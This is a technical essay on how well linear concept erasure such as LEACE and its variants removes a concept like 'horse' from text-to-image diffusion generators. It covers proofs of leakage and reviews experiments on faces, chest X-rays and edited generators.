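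The denoiser's depth also helps it recover the concept. After one layer has made the concept linearly readable, later layers can amplify it with linear operations. Each cross-attention layer receives the same prompt embedding, so even if the concept is removed from one layer's output, the next can extract it again.

The denoising steps multiply these chances. In the example, k depends on the query, which comes from the noisy latent, so the query differs between patches and changes as the picture forms. Over about 50 steps, the denoiser therefore computes many different nonlinear functions of one fixed embedding. Small effects of a leftover horse signal could accumulate in the latent or cancel out, and the LEACE theorem does not limit their total.

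### Concept scrubbing

An obvious response is to erase the concept again after every layer. *LEACE* does this for language models under the name concept scrubbing, and the order of the work matters. An edit at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers. If someone fits every eraser on the unedited model and then switches them all on together, the later ones will meet vectors with different averages from those they were fitted to, and they may fail to equalise the class means. Concept scrubbing avoids this by moving through the model in order:

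1. Collect the vectors at the first layer for a large sample of text, and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the edit to those vectors and run them through the layer.
3. Fit LEACE to the vectors that arrive at the next layer, apply it, and continue to the end.

Storing the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them at each stage avoids this, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

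The experiments scrubbed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. The erasers were fitted on about 4 million tokens, and the models were evaluated on another 4 million. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so removing dimensions does not by itself explain the increase. A related eraser that does not adjust for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 obtained by predicting words from their frequency alone.

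These results are good evidence that language models depend heavily on linear information about parts of speech, but they do not show that scrubbing removed all usable information about them. A loss of 1.73 is still far better than word frequencies alone would give, and some of the remaining performance could depend on nonlinear information. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts that measure the model's behavior.

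In the constructed example, the class means differ after the layer with two heads, and concept scrubbing would remove that difference by fitting LEACE there. But the next cross-attention layer would take the embedding as input again, so it would need its own eraser, fitted with all the earlier edits in place. Each denoising step would also need its own erasers, fitted the same way, because edits at one step change the latent at the next.

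*SHIFT* (2026) steers generators in which text and image tokens pass through the same blocks, and in its general form it estimates a separate direction for each text token, block and step. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues compute each layer's covariance matrix once per model, so it cannot reflect the edits made for a particular concept. If only the covariance matrix is outdated, the edit is larger than necessary but linear guardedness still holds, whereas an outdated difference between the class means would break it.

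Even in a fully scrubbed generator, the guarantee would not cover the layers after the last edit or the autoencoder, which are also nonlinear.

### The case for linear erasure

Such constructions matter less if trained networks seldom store concepts this way. *LEACE* cites research in which networks appear to encode features in linear subspaces, and suggests that successful erasure may not require nonlinear methods. If "horse" is essentially one direction in the embedding and the denoiser relies on that direction, removing it might be enough in practice.

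There is considerable evidence for linear structure in both a generator's text encoder and its denoiser. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether the text vectors of CLIP, whose text encoder many generators use, record which colour belongs to which object. Linear classifiers named the correct colour in 99% to 100% of held-out texts on three datasets, where guessing would have been right 12% to 25% of the time. They succeeded even though "an orange square and a blue triangle" contains the same words as "a blue square and an orange triangle", which might suggest that telling them apart requires a nonlinear combination of features. For diffusion models, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite earlier work in which linear classifiers could extract a scene's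 depth from a denoiser's activations long before the picture was finished.

Even when a linear classifier can find a concept before erasure, the network may also store that concept in a nonlinear form. Linear erasure then suffices only if the nonlinear remainder is too weak to matter. He and colleagues tested this by using LEACE to remove attributes of faces, such as smiling, from the image vectors of four encoders, including CLIP. They trained new classifiers on the erased vectors and recorded how often each scored a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, where chance is 50%. On new faces, linear classifiers did so 54% to 55% of the time and small neural networks 86% to 90%. A nonlinear predictor can therefore still find a great deal in a trained encoder's vectors after linear erasure, although the figures may differ for "horse" because these were image vectors, not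 prompt embeddings.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claim that networks represent all features as directions from the weaker claim that they represent some features this way. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak claim has ample support, but it doesn't establish whether any particular concept is represented as a direction. The mathematical results that predict linear structure also apply only to a language model's last layer, which is followed directly by a linear map to the next word. A prompt embedding comes at the end of a text encoder, but it feeds into a denoiser instead of a linear map.

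A trained network can represent one description of a game board linearly while another, equally natural description requires a nonlinear combination of features. The survey describes an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black stones from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time, but they could tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's 99% of the time. A stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Its color therefore depends on whether two facts agree, just as the concept in the constructed attention head depends on whether two numbers agree.

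Curved representations also occur in image generators. Butt and colleagues gave FLUX.1 prompts for five ordered levels of an attribute, such as hair from straight to coily, and recorded the activations. The activations for the intermediate levels did not lie on a straight line between the two extremes. When they moved the activations along that line, the generated hair stayed the same for a while and then jumped to the other extreme. Moving them along a curve fitted through all five levels gave smoother transitions. For a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes only one direction from each vector, so if a concept varies along a curve, some of that variation can remain after erasure.

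The argument for linear erasure must also account for what a denoiser can extract from concepts that have their own directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes how features are represented from how they are decoded, and proves a gap between linear and nonlinear decoding even when the features are represented linearly.

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that removing a concept from the text embedding is enough to keep it out of the picture because the embedding largely determines what the generator draws. This is plausible if the removal is complete. But the paper's method relies on features that a separate network has learned, and its argument does not show that making the class means equal removes a concept completely.

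### What a frozen denoiser would use

The best evidence against linear erasure comes from classifiers trained on the erased vectors. He et al. trained neural networks on labeled erased examples, and Ravfogel et al. trained a softmax classifier specifically to reveal gender. But someone who puts an eraser in front of an existing generator normally doesn't retrain the denoiser. The denoiser learned to draw from unedited embeddings and was never trained to use whatever information LEACE leaves behind.

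How a model is trained can greatly affect how much it uses the information in a vector. In the test with two professions, classifiers trained only to predict a person's profession leaked much less about gender than those trained to reveal gender. In the biography test from *LEACE*, refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors undid much of the improvement. CLIP is an example without any erasure. Its text vectors record which colour belongs to which object, but its standard way of matching captions to images hardly uses this information. Given a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time, close to chance. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by training one additional linear map.

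A frozen denoiser may still recover the concept after erasure. During training, it could learn to use any property of the embedding, linear or not, that helped it predict the noise in pictures of horses. LEACE changes the vectors as little as it can, so many of the nonlinear properties will survive. In the constructed example, LEACE changes nothing, so a frozen head with k = 2 leaks exactly as much after the edit as before. But a denoiser may have learned to use the nonlinear properties only in combination with the direction that LEACE removes, in which case they could have little effect on their own.

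Any protection from frozen weights may also be temporary. If the owner later fine-tunes the generator with the eraser in place, the denoiser will learn from erased embeddings, and the results for specially trained classifiers will become more relevant. *LEACE* raises a similar concern that, if a network is trained with concept scrubbing built in, the optimiser might get around the constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way.

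## Can a concept stay readable within one kind of prompt after it is erased overall?

The leaks in the previous section all depend on a nonlinear step, but even a linear predictor may still detect the horse among prompts with the same setting, such as a ranch or a street. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. It can occur because LEACE equalises the averages for prompts with and without a horse only over all prompts together, so they can still differ within one setting. A denoiser draws from one prompt at a time, and that prompt places the horse in a particular setting.

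### Horses on ranches and on streets

Suppose that 80% of the prompts with a horse mention a ranch and 20% mention a street, and that the shares are the other way round for prompts without a horse. After erasure, one coordinate of the embedding has these averages:

| | Street | Ranch | Both settings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a horse | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| With a horse | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

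The coordinate has the same overall average with and without a horse, so it linearly guards the concept. Within each setting, though, a horse lowers the average by 0.6. If individual prompts vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, then 92% of the time a random ranch prompt with a horse has a lower value than a random ranch prompt without one, and the same is true for street prompts. If we instead pair prompts with and without a horse from all settings together, ranking by this coordinate gets at most 55% of pairs right, where chance is 50%.

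LEACE can produce exactly these numbers from a simple embedding. Let x₁ average 1 for prompts with a horse and 0 for the rest, and let x₂ average 1 for ranches and 0 for streets. The difference between the class means is δ = (1, 0.6), because horse prompts mention ranches more often. Any edit that sends δ to zero can depend on the original vector only through

x₂ − 0.6x₁

which is the coordinate in the table. To compensate for the extra ranches among the horse prompts, the edit makes every horse prompt look less like a ranch.

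The edit therefore distorts the setting too. The ranch coordinate of "a horse on a ranch" was 1 higher than that of "a taxi on a street" before the edit and is 0.4 higher after it. The gap between "a barn on a ranch" and "a horse on a street" has grown from 1 to 1.6.

A denoiser could recover the horse from this one coordinate with a nonlinear function. Values above 0.2 suggest a ranch and values below 0.2 suggest a street, and within each setting the lower values suggest a horse. But a frozen denoiser might not draw the horse. If it learned to treat this coordinate as a sign of a ranch, it might respond to the lower value by drawing a less ranch-like picture.

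### Why one edit cannot do both

He and colleagues proved that no eraser can avoid this problem if the setting and the concept are associated and the erased vectors keep a linear signal for the setting. Let p₁ be the share of horse prompts that mention a ranch, and p₀ the share among the other prompts. Suppose the erased vectors linearly guard the concept within each setting. Ranch prompts then have the same average vector, m_R, with or without a horse, and street prompts likewise have one average, m_S. The overall averages are

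E[X | Z = 1] = m_S + p₁(m_R − m_S)

E[X | Z = 0] = m_S + p₀(m_R − m_S)

and their difference is (p₁ − p₀)(m_R − m_S). If the vectors also guard the concept overall, this difference must be zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, m_R must equal m_S. By the theorem about equal means, a linear predictor then gains nothing about the setting either.

In the horse example, p₁ − p₀ is 0.6, so an owner who wants linear guardedness both overall and within each setting must give up the linear difference between ranches and streets. The proof uses only the averages of the erased vectors, so a different formula for the edit would not avoid this. Requiring full independence leads to a similar conflict.

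LEACE can also leave conditional leakage when the setting and the concept are unrelated. Suppose half of the prompts are set on a ranch and half on a street, whether or not they mention a horse. A horse shifts the vector by (1, 0) on a ranch and by (0, 1) on a street, so the average shift is (½, ½). After LEACE removes this difference, only x₁ − x₂ remains. A horse raises that value by 1 on a ranch and lowers it by 1 on a street. In general, He and colleagues show that LEACE leaves a linear signal in at least one setting whenever the two shifts are nonzero and not parallel.

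*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) reports that CLIP's embeddings of composite concepts are often close to sums of their parts. In that case, mentioning a horse would shift the vector in about the same way in every prompt, so the shifts would be roughly parallel. In an example from *DOS* (2025), adding the difference between "Arctic" and "desert" to CLIP's embedding of "A camel" changed the background to an arctic scene and kept the camel.

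Context can still change what a word's vector represents. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated pictures from the vectors of a single item in each prompt. In about 11% of 15,950 pairs of items, context caused the picture to include the other item too. For example, the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produced a pool table. For T5, the main text encoder of FLUX, sums may be a worse approximation. *CGCE* (2025) reports that linear projection only partly erased a concept from generators that use T5, and attributes this to entangled, nonlinear embeddings. Other differences between the generators could also contribute.

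### Erasing within each setting

He and colleagues propose a variant called task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which gives up overall guardedness and equalises the averages within each setting. For horses, it would work as follows:

1. Label the fitting prompts for both horse and setting.
2. Within each setting, compute the difference between the average vectors with and without a horse.
3. Remove both differences together, as LEACE does for a concept with more than two values, using the covariance of all prompts.

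The result is a single affine edit that removes at most two directions and, like LEACE, changes the vectors as little as its condition allows. Users can apply it to a new prompt without knowing the prompt's setting. By contrast, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a system that fits a separate LEACE projection for each label and must predict the label to choose between them.

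In the horse example, the difference is (1, 0) in both settings, so TC-LEACE removes the signal in x₁ and keeps the signal in x₂. Real prompts mention far more than two settings. If a horse shifts the vector in the same direction in all of them, removing one direction is enough. Otherwise, the edit may have to remove a direction for every setting, and its guarantee covers only the settings with labelled prompts.

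TC-LEACE also lets a predictor guess the concept from the setting alone. A predictor that answers "horse" for every ranch prompt is right 80% of the time. He and colleagues call such guessing imputation and treat it as acceptable, because they study hospitals that share data so that others can predict a particular diagnosis, but the owner of an image generator may find it less acceptable. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a generator with Van Gogh's style erased still produced that style for "A painting of starry night." A ranch prompt might similarly produce a picture with a horse even if the embedding contained no separate information about horses.

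### Tests on faces

The erased face vectors in the previous section came from a larger experiment. He and colleagues compared the two erasers on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with labels for 40 attributes. Each test paired an attribute to erase, such as high cheekbones, with one to keep, such as smiling, which served as the setting. Of 100 pairs chosen in advance, 85 had enough photographs of every combination. The four encoders were CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

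The researchers fitted the erasers on one group of people, trained attackers on the erased vectors of a second group, and tested the attackers on a third. The attackers were logistic regressions or neural networks with two hidden layers, and in the conditional test they also received the kept attribute. The score was again how often an attacker ranked a face with the erased attribute above one without it, but it compared only faces that matched on the kept attribute.

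After LEACE, the better attacker scored between 86.0% and 90.0% on average, depending on the encoder. It kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that it had on the unedited vectors. Most of the remaining advantage was nonlinear. On CLIP's vectors, the logistic regression scored only 57.9%, or 61.9% in the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

The neural networks' high scores are weak evidence that overall and conditional guardedness conflict, because networks did about as well without the kept attribute and without the restriction to matching faces. The smaller linear leak is more relevant because it grew with the association between the two attributes, as the proof would suggest.

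LEACE also made the kept attribute harder to predict with a linear classifier. Most of this loss came from comparing faces that differed in the erased attribute. A formula using only the unedited vectors explained 92% to 96% of the variation in that part across attribute pairs. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of it in the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant in the planned test after correction for multiple comparisons. Conditional leakage was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points lower with TC-LEACE than with LEACE.

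### Tests on chest X-rays

The second dataset contained 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label to keep was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. This association is stronger than the one between horses and ranches in the example.

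The table gives the results for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. All figures are ranking scores, for which chance is 50%.

| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all images | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| The same, logistic regression only | 82.2% | 60.6% | 62.4% |
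| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 91.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |

After LEACE, the attack scored 77.1% for the tube among images with the same diagnosis, so the vectors still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A hospital that checked only the score on all images might miss this, because that score was below the 88.6% that knowing the diagnosis alone would give. The owner of an image generator could make the same mistake by testing a horse eraser only on a mixture of ranch and street prompts.

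TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's loss on pneumothorax from 17.6 points to 4.2, while conditional leakage stayed almost the same. With two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, it avoided about three quarters of the loss, but conditional leakage rose by 2.5 and 2.3 points.

TC-LEACE's guarantee, like LEACE's, holds only on the fitting data, so the linear attacker's 62.4% does not contradict it. Those data contained only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the method had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from them. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on data that included the test images. After LEACE, the logistic regression then scored 56.4% among images without a pneumothorax and 53.0% among images with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 50.2% and 48.3%. The linear leak that the proof predicts was therefore real but small. A neural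 network still scored 65.5% after TC-LEACE.

Another method, orthogonalization, made conditional leakage worse. It subtracts the overall mean difference from every vector labeled as having a tube. A neural network's score among images with the same diagnosis rose from 87.7% to 94.4%. In the horse example, this method would subtract 0.6 from the ranch coordinate of every horse prompt, although that coordinate originally carried no information about horses within a setting.

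### Evidence from text encoders

These experiments used image encoders and trained classifiers, not image generators. The proof applies to any vectors, including prompt embeddings. But we can only infer from the image experiments how much a real prompt embedding reveals about the concept within one setting, and whether a denoiser would use that information. No one seems to have published a test of whether the concept stays readable among prompts with the same setting after LEACE is applied to a generator's prompt embeddings.

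The nearest test is in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which paired prompts that described nudity with prompts for the same scene without it. Linear classifiers could separate the two groups at every layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. *TEA* then retrained the encoder to make the groups indistinguishable to a second network. This made the two groups harder to separate at every layer, especially the last ones, but the nudity prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated captions.

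In a text encoder, too, comparing prompts within one scene can give a very different result from comparing prompts of all kinds. But the unrelated captions differed from the nudity prompts in much more than nudity, and retraining an encoder is not the same as applying LEACE, so the result doesn't show how much LEACE would leave behind.

Research on gender bias has examined pictures for one profession at a time. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, applied linear erasers to the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3 and scored the gender balance of the pictures for 100 professions, from 0 (all one gender) to 1 (an equal split). One eraser, SAL, raised the score only from 0.167 to 0.217. This result is weak evidence about conditional leakage, because the prompts named a profession and no gender. The imbalance is closer to imputation, in which the generator fills in a gender it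 associates with the profession.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, estimated a separate gender direction for each profession because men and women were unevenly distributed across the professions in their data. Each direction is the difference between the averages for men and women in one profession, much like the differences that TC-LEACE removes. Their method shifts the text encoder's vectors along these directions by a chosen amount, which does not necessarily make the averages equal. They evaluated the resulting pictures but did not test whether gender was still readable from the vectors.

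## What happens to the pictures when LEACE is applied inside a generator?

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues edited the output of every cross-attention layer in two generators, SDXL and SANA, and scored the resulting pictures. The paper is mainly about switching one concept for another, but an appendix reports results for erasing concepts with LEACE at several strengths. At the strength to which the theorem applies, one of the generators still drew horses almost as before. Judging by the scores, doubling that strength removed the concept in every test, even though a linear classifier can then detect the concept in the edited layer outputs as well as it could without any edit.

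### Ordinary steering and LEACE

Steering methods change what a model produces by moving its activations along chosen directions. To erase a concept, they usually do what *CASteer* does: they scale δ, the difference between the class means, to length 1 and remove each activation's component along the resulting vector s:

h − (s·h)s

*MidSteer* proves that this edit is identical to LEACE if the activations have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. With μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, the LEACE formula becomes

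r(x) = x − δ(δ·x)/(δ·δ) = x − (s·x)s

Real activations are not standardised in this way. For them, steering is the orthogonal projection along δ, which achieves linear guardedness but changes the activations more than LEACE does. If steering and LEACE use the same δ and produce different pictures, linear guardedness cannot explain the difference, because both methods achieve it.

### The experiment and the score

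For each concept, Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to estimate how the activations vary with the concept, and 50,000 general prompts to estimate the covariance matrix of the activations. They tested the edited generator on 80 templates, such as "a photo of a horse", "a tattoo of a horse" and "the origami horse". With 10 random seeds per template, this gave 800 pictures per concept. To check for side effects, they used the same templates with other words, such as "cow" or "motorcycle".

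*MidSteer* measured the concept by CLIP score. CLIP turns a picture and a text into vectors, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them. The standard version multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero. *MidSteer* reports the result times 100, so a score of 71 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.28.

Pictures without a horse still score well above zero for "horse". Without any edit, SDXL's horse pictures average 71.0, its cow pictures 54.6, its motorcycle pictures 51.8 and its pictures of legislators 44.8. The motorcycle prompts can serve as reference prompts, which leave out the concept and give a baseline for the edited pictures. An edited horse picture that scores near 52 therefore suggests that the horse is gone.

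### What the strength does to the guarantee

With erasure strength β, the edit is

r(x) = x − βM(x − μ), where M = δδᵀΣ⁻¹ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

As shown earlier, this multiplies both the difference between the class means and the covariance with the label by 1 − β, so the guarantee holds only at β = 1.

At any strength β other than 1, the edit destroys no information. Because M² = M, a second edit with strength β/(β − 1) undoes the first. For example, an edit with strength 3 undoes one with β = 1.5, and repeating an edit with β = 2 undoes it. A linear classifier can include this second edit in its own weights and reach the same accuracy and loss as on the unedited activations.

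Setting β = 2 doesn't change mutual information either, so the data-processing inequality limits the picture no more tightly than it did before the edit. If horses disappear at that strength, the cause must be how the denoiser responds to the edited activations.

### The erasure results

The table gives the average CLIP score for the erased concept. For comparison, the last column shows how unedited pictures of a related concept score for the same word.

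| Generator and erased concept | No edit | β = 1 | β = 2 | Related pictures, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, horse | 71.0 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 54.6 (cow) |
| SDXL, chihuahua | 75.9 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 57.9 (dog) |
| SDXL, Snoopy | 74.3 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 (Mickey Mouse) |
| SANA, horse | 72.1 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 55.3 (cow) |
| SANA, chihuahua | 76.4 | 73.0 | 49.3 | 62.0 (dog) |
| SANA, Snoopy | 79.7 | 57.0 | 44.8 | 56.3 (Mickey Mouse) |

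(The appendix labels the fourth row as SDXL, but its unedited scores match those in the other SANA tables.)

At β = 1, SANA clearly still draws horses and chihuahuas. If every picture scored either like an unedited picture of the animal or like the average picture at β = 2, about 95% of SANA's horse pictures would still show a horse, and about 87% of its chihuahua pictures would still show a chihuahua.

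The other four results at β = 1 are harder to interpret, because the scores fall to about the level of related pictures. For SDXL's horses, the same calculation gives 38% of pictures with a horse, but it would give only 15% if the pictures without a horse looked like cows. The average CLIP score of 57.1 could also arise if every picture showed some vaguely horse-like animal. The average cannot distinguish these cases, so finding out how often a horse appears would require counting horses, with a trained detector or by eye.

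The related pictures are an imperfect standard too. "A photo of a dog" may well produce an occasional chihuahua, which would raise the dog pictures' score for "chihuahua".

*MidSteer* also tests the erasure of horses and dogs in three language models, Llama 2 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Another language model rated each text's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. At β = 1, the scores stayed between 8.5 and 8.7 in all six tests, compared with 8.6 or 8.7 before the edit. This is only weak evidence about the theorem, because the edits covered the outputs of the self-attention layers, and in these models each token's vector also has a path around those layers. The word "horse" could therefore still reach later layers.

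The image generators' results at β = 2 make sense if the denoiser still uses the direction of δ as it learned to in training. The edit gives horse prompts a lower value in that direction than the average for prompts without a horse. A classifier trained on the edited activations would learn that low values now indicate a horse. The denoiser's weights are frozen, so it would still respond to low values as it did in training and draw something other than a horse. That would also explain why SDXL's score for "horse" ends up below that of its motorcycle pictures.

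Higher strengths did not always lower the score. SANA's score for "horse" fell further to 48.8 at β = 4 but rose back to 53.7 at β = 5. The scores measure only how well the pictures match a word, not whether a strongly edited picture is still usable as a picture of a ranch.

### Turning horses into motorcycles

The switching experiments show more directly that β = 2 preserves the information. In these experiments, LEACE acts on the difference between horse and motorcycle prompts. The SDXL results follow.

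| Prompt | Scored for | No edit | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | "horse" | 71.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 |
| Horse | "motorcycle" | 49.1 | 56.5 | 68.8 |
| Motorcycle | "horse" | 51.8 | 52.7 | 67.6 |
| Motorcycle | "motorcycle" | 70.7 | 71.2 | 53.3 |

At β = 2 the two concepts swap. Anyone who knows about the edit can look at a picture of a motorcycle and infer that the prompt asked for a horse, so they can recover the label from the picture about as well as before the edit.

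The column for β = 1 is more relevant to the theorem. If the edit works as intended, horse prompts and motorcycle prompts have the same average activation, and a linear predictor does no better with the activations than without them. The pictures still differ, with horse prompts scoring 65.0 for "horse" and motorcycle prompts 52.7, and the motorcycles are as recognisable as before the edit. In SANA, the corresponding scores for "horse" are 68.7 and 51.6.

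This experiment also shows why the owner in the running example has reason to be careful with β = 2. An edit of that strength reflects activations about the average, so prompts far on the other side of the average from "horse" can begin to produce horses. This did not happen with motorcycles in the erasure tests, which had no second concept to switch to. At β = 2, SDXL's motorcycle pictures still scored 70.6 for "motorcycle". But those tests covered only a handful of other concepts.

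### Did the guarantee hold at β = 1?

We can't yet conclude that SANA draws horses from linearly guarded activations. It is doubtful that the activations were guarded while it drew the horses, because Gaintseva and colleagues apparently fitted the edits on the unedited generator instead of fitting them one layer at a time, in order, as concept scrubbing does.

Only the first cross-attention layer at the first denoising step is then certain to receive the kind of input it had during fitting. Everywhere else, the difference between the class means may have changed. If only its size has changed, the edit still removes all of it, because the amount LEACE subtracts scales with the difference. If its direction has changed, part of it remains even at β = 1.

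Patches and denoising steps raise the same problem as token positions. An edit folded into a layer's weights, as *MidSteer* recommends, is the same for every patch at every step, so it can equalise only the class means pooled across patches and steps. The means may still differ in the patches where a horse is taking shape, or in the early steps that determine the picture's layout.

In SDXL, information about the horse can also bypass these edits through the pooled vector, although *CASteer* (Gaintseva et al.) describes cross-attention as the only place where information from the prompt enters the model.

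The horses that survive at β = 1 therefore have at least two possible explanations. The denoiser may be using information that LEACE leaves in linearly guarded activations, as in the two-head attention example, or linear guardedness may have failed at some layers. To tell which, someone would have to run the generator with all the edits on and check whether the class means of the activations are equal at each layer and step. *MidSteer* reports only scores of the finished pictures.

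The test prompts also make the task easier than the one an owner would face. Each template names the concept outright and adds a medium or a quality, such as "a sketch of" or "a blurry photo of". None puts a horse on a ranch or a street, so the tests can't show whether the edit works equally well in both settings.

### Side effects on other concepts

LEACE is clearly better than plain steering at preserving other concepts. At β = 2, the two methods reduced the erased concept's score by similar amounts, with final scores at most 1.3 points apart. The table shows the effect on the related concept. FID (Fréchet inception distance) uses features from an image-recognition network to measure how much the edited pictures, as a group, differ from the unedited ones. It is zero if nothing has changed.

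| Erased concept and related concept | CLIP score, no edit | CLIP score, steering | CLIP score, LEACE | FID, steering | FID, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, horse and cow | 72.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 33.1 |
| SDXL, chihuahua and dog | 66.3 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 155.5 | 61.1 |
| SDXL, Snoopy and Mickey Mouse | 73.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 90.5 | 48.2 |
| SANA, horse and cow | 73.8 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 93.0 | 20.9 |
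| SANA, chihuahua and dog | 68.1 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 143.6 | 47.1 |
| SANA, Snoopy and Mickey Mouse | 76.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 168.3 | 30.5 |

This advantage comes from the other half of the LEACE theorem, which guarantees that the edit is the smallest possible. In the earlier example with horses and brightness, a bright scene with no horse signal has the vector (1, 1). Steering measures the horse signal by x₁ alone, so it subtracts 1 from the first number even though there is no horse to remove. LEACE measures it by x₁ − x₂, which is zero here, so it leaves the vector unchanged. The same probably applies to a cow prompt, because its activations share many features with those of horse prompts.

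The advantage is smaller or absent for distant concepts. Erasing horses from SDXL at β = 2 changed pictures of legislators slightly more with LEACE (FID 34.1) than with steering (30.3). LEACE also damages related concepts at high enough strengths. At β = 5, SDXL's cow pictures scored only 56.4 for "cow". Some of the SANA figures look like errors. For example, after LEACE erases Snoopy, the FID for SpongeBob is 19.3 at β = 2, 200.5 at β = 3 and 29.0 at β = 4.

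### Edits that give up the guarantee

Some methods deliberately depart from LEACE to protect other concepts. *CASteer* offers a version that subtracts the component along s only where it is positive, since a patch with a negative component probably contains nothing to erase. Gaintseva and colleagues note that this clipped edit can no longer be written as a matrix.

Clipping also removes the guarantee, even at β = 1. Suppose the component along s is always 1 for horse prompts, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability for the others. The class means are 1 and 0. The clipped edit turns every 1 into 0 but leaves every −1 unchanged, so the means become 0 and −0.5. Half the difference remains, whereas the unclipped edit would set every value to 0.

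Measurements in *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this matters in practice. At the default threshold, a gate of this kind selected for editing 65% of the activations for concepts that it should have left alone. It also missed 21% of the activations for the target concept, so the generator used those unedited.

The clipped method works well on pictures, although no theorem about linear predictors covers it. In the same study, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made pictures from prompts that often lead to nudity without naming it, and a detector counted the exposed body parts. It found 612 in the unedited generator's pictures and 24 after *CASteer*. The best of seven other existing methods left 83. Unlike an average CLIP score, this count measures the unwanted content directly.

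*RASteer* also changes the direction. It finds the directions that represent the concepts to keep, then partly removes their overlap with the erasure direction. When Wu and colleagues removed all of the overlap, other characters were better preserved, but Snoopy, the target, remained recognisable. They therefore remove less where the overlap is large.

The change affects linear guardedness because it can leave part of the mean difference δ in place. Let o be the share of δ's squared length that lies in the span of the directions to keep, and let d be the rest of δ, scaled to length 1. Removing the component along d at full strength, without clipping, leaves a mean difference whose squared length is o times the original. If o = 0.36, the remaining difference is 60% as long as before.

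Protecting other concepts does not have to cost the guarantee, at least in the algebra. An edit can measure the concept along d but subtract along δ:

x − δ(d·x)/(d·δ)

This sends δ to zero and does not change any vector in the span of the directions to keep, because d is perpendicular to them. The edit is larger when δ overlaps heavily with those directions, since d·δ is then small. *MidSteer* mentions an existing eraser, SPLINCE, that uses oblique projections for a similar purpose.

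### Exact algebra and inexact pictures

Other methods apply projections to the weights that turn prompt embeddings into keys and values. Their guarantee differs from linear guardedness, but they show how well an exact guarantee about vectors carries over to pictures.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, begin with the embedding c of the concept's name. They project c onto the span of some safe concepts, which gives a substitute c*. Then they change the weight matrix W so that c produces what c* produced before, while the embeddings of all protected concepts produce exactly what they always did. If u is the part of c that is perpendicular to the protected embeddings, the change is

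ΔW = W(c* − c)uᵀ/(u·u)

Since u·c = u·u, the new matrix sends c to Wc*. Since u is perpendicular to every protected embedding, the new matrix doesn't change the outputs for those embeddings. Both results hold exactly as long as c is not in the span of the protected embeddings.

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object, erasing one at a time. An image classifier recognised the target object in 85.9% of pictures before erasure and 0.8% after. On FLUX the share fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, although churches still appeared in 12% of pictures after they were erased. Artists' styles were harder to erase. The average recognition rate for the erased style fell from 79.5% to 11.7%, but Picasso's was still 26.0%.

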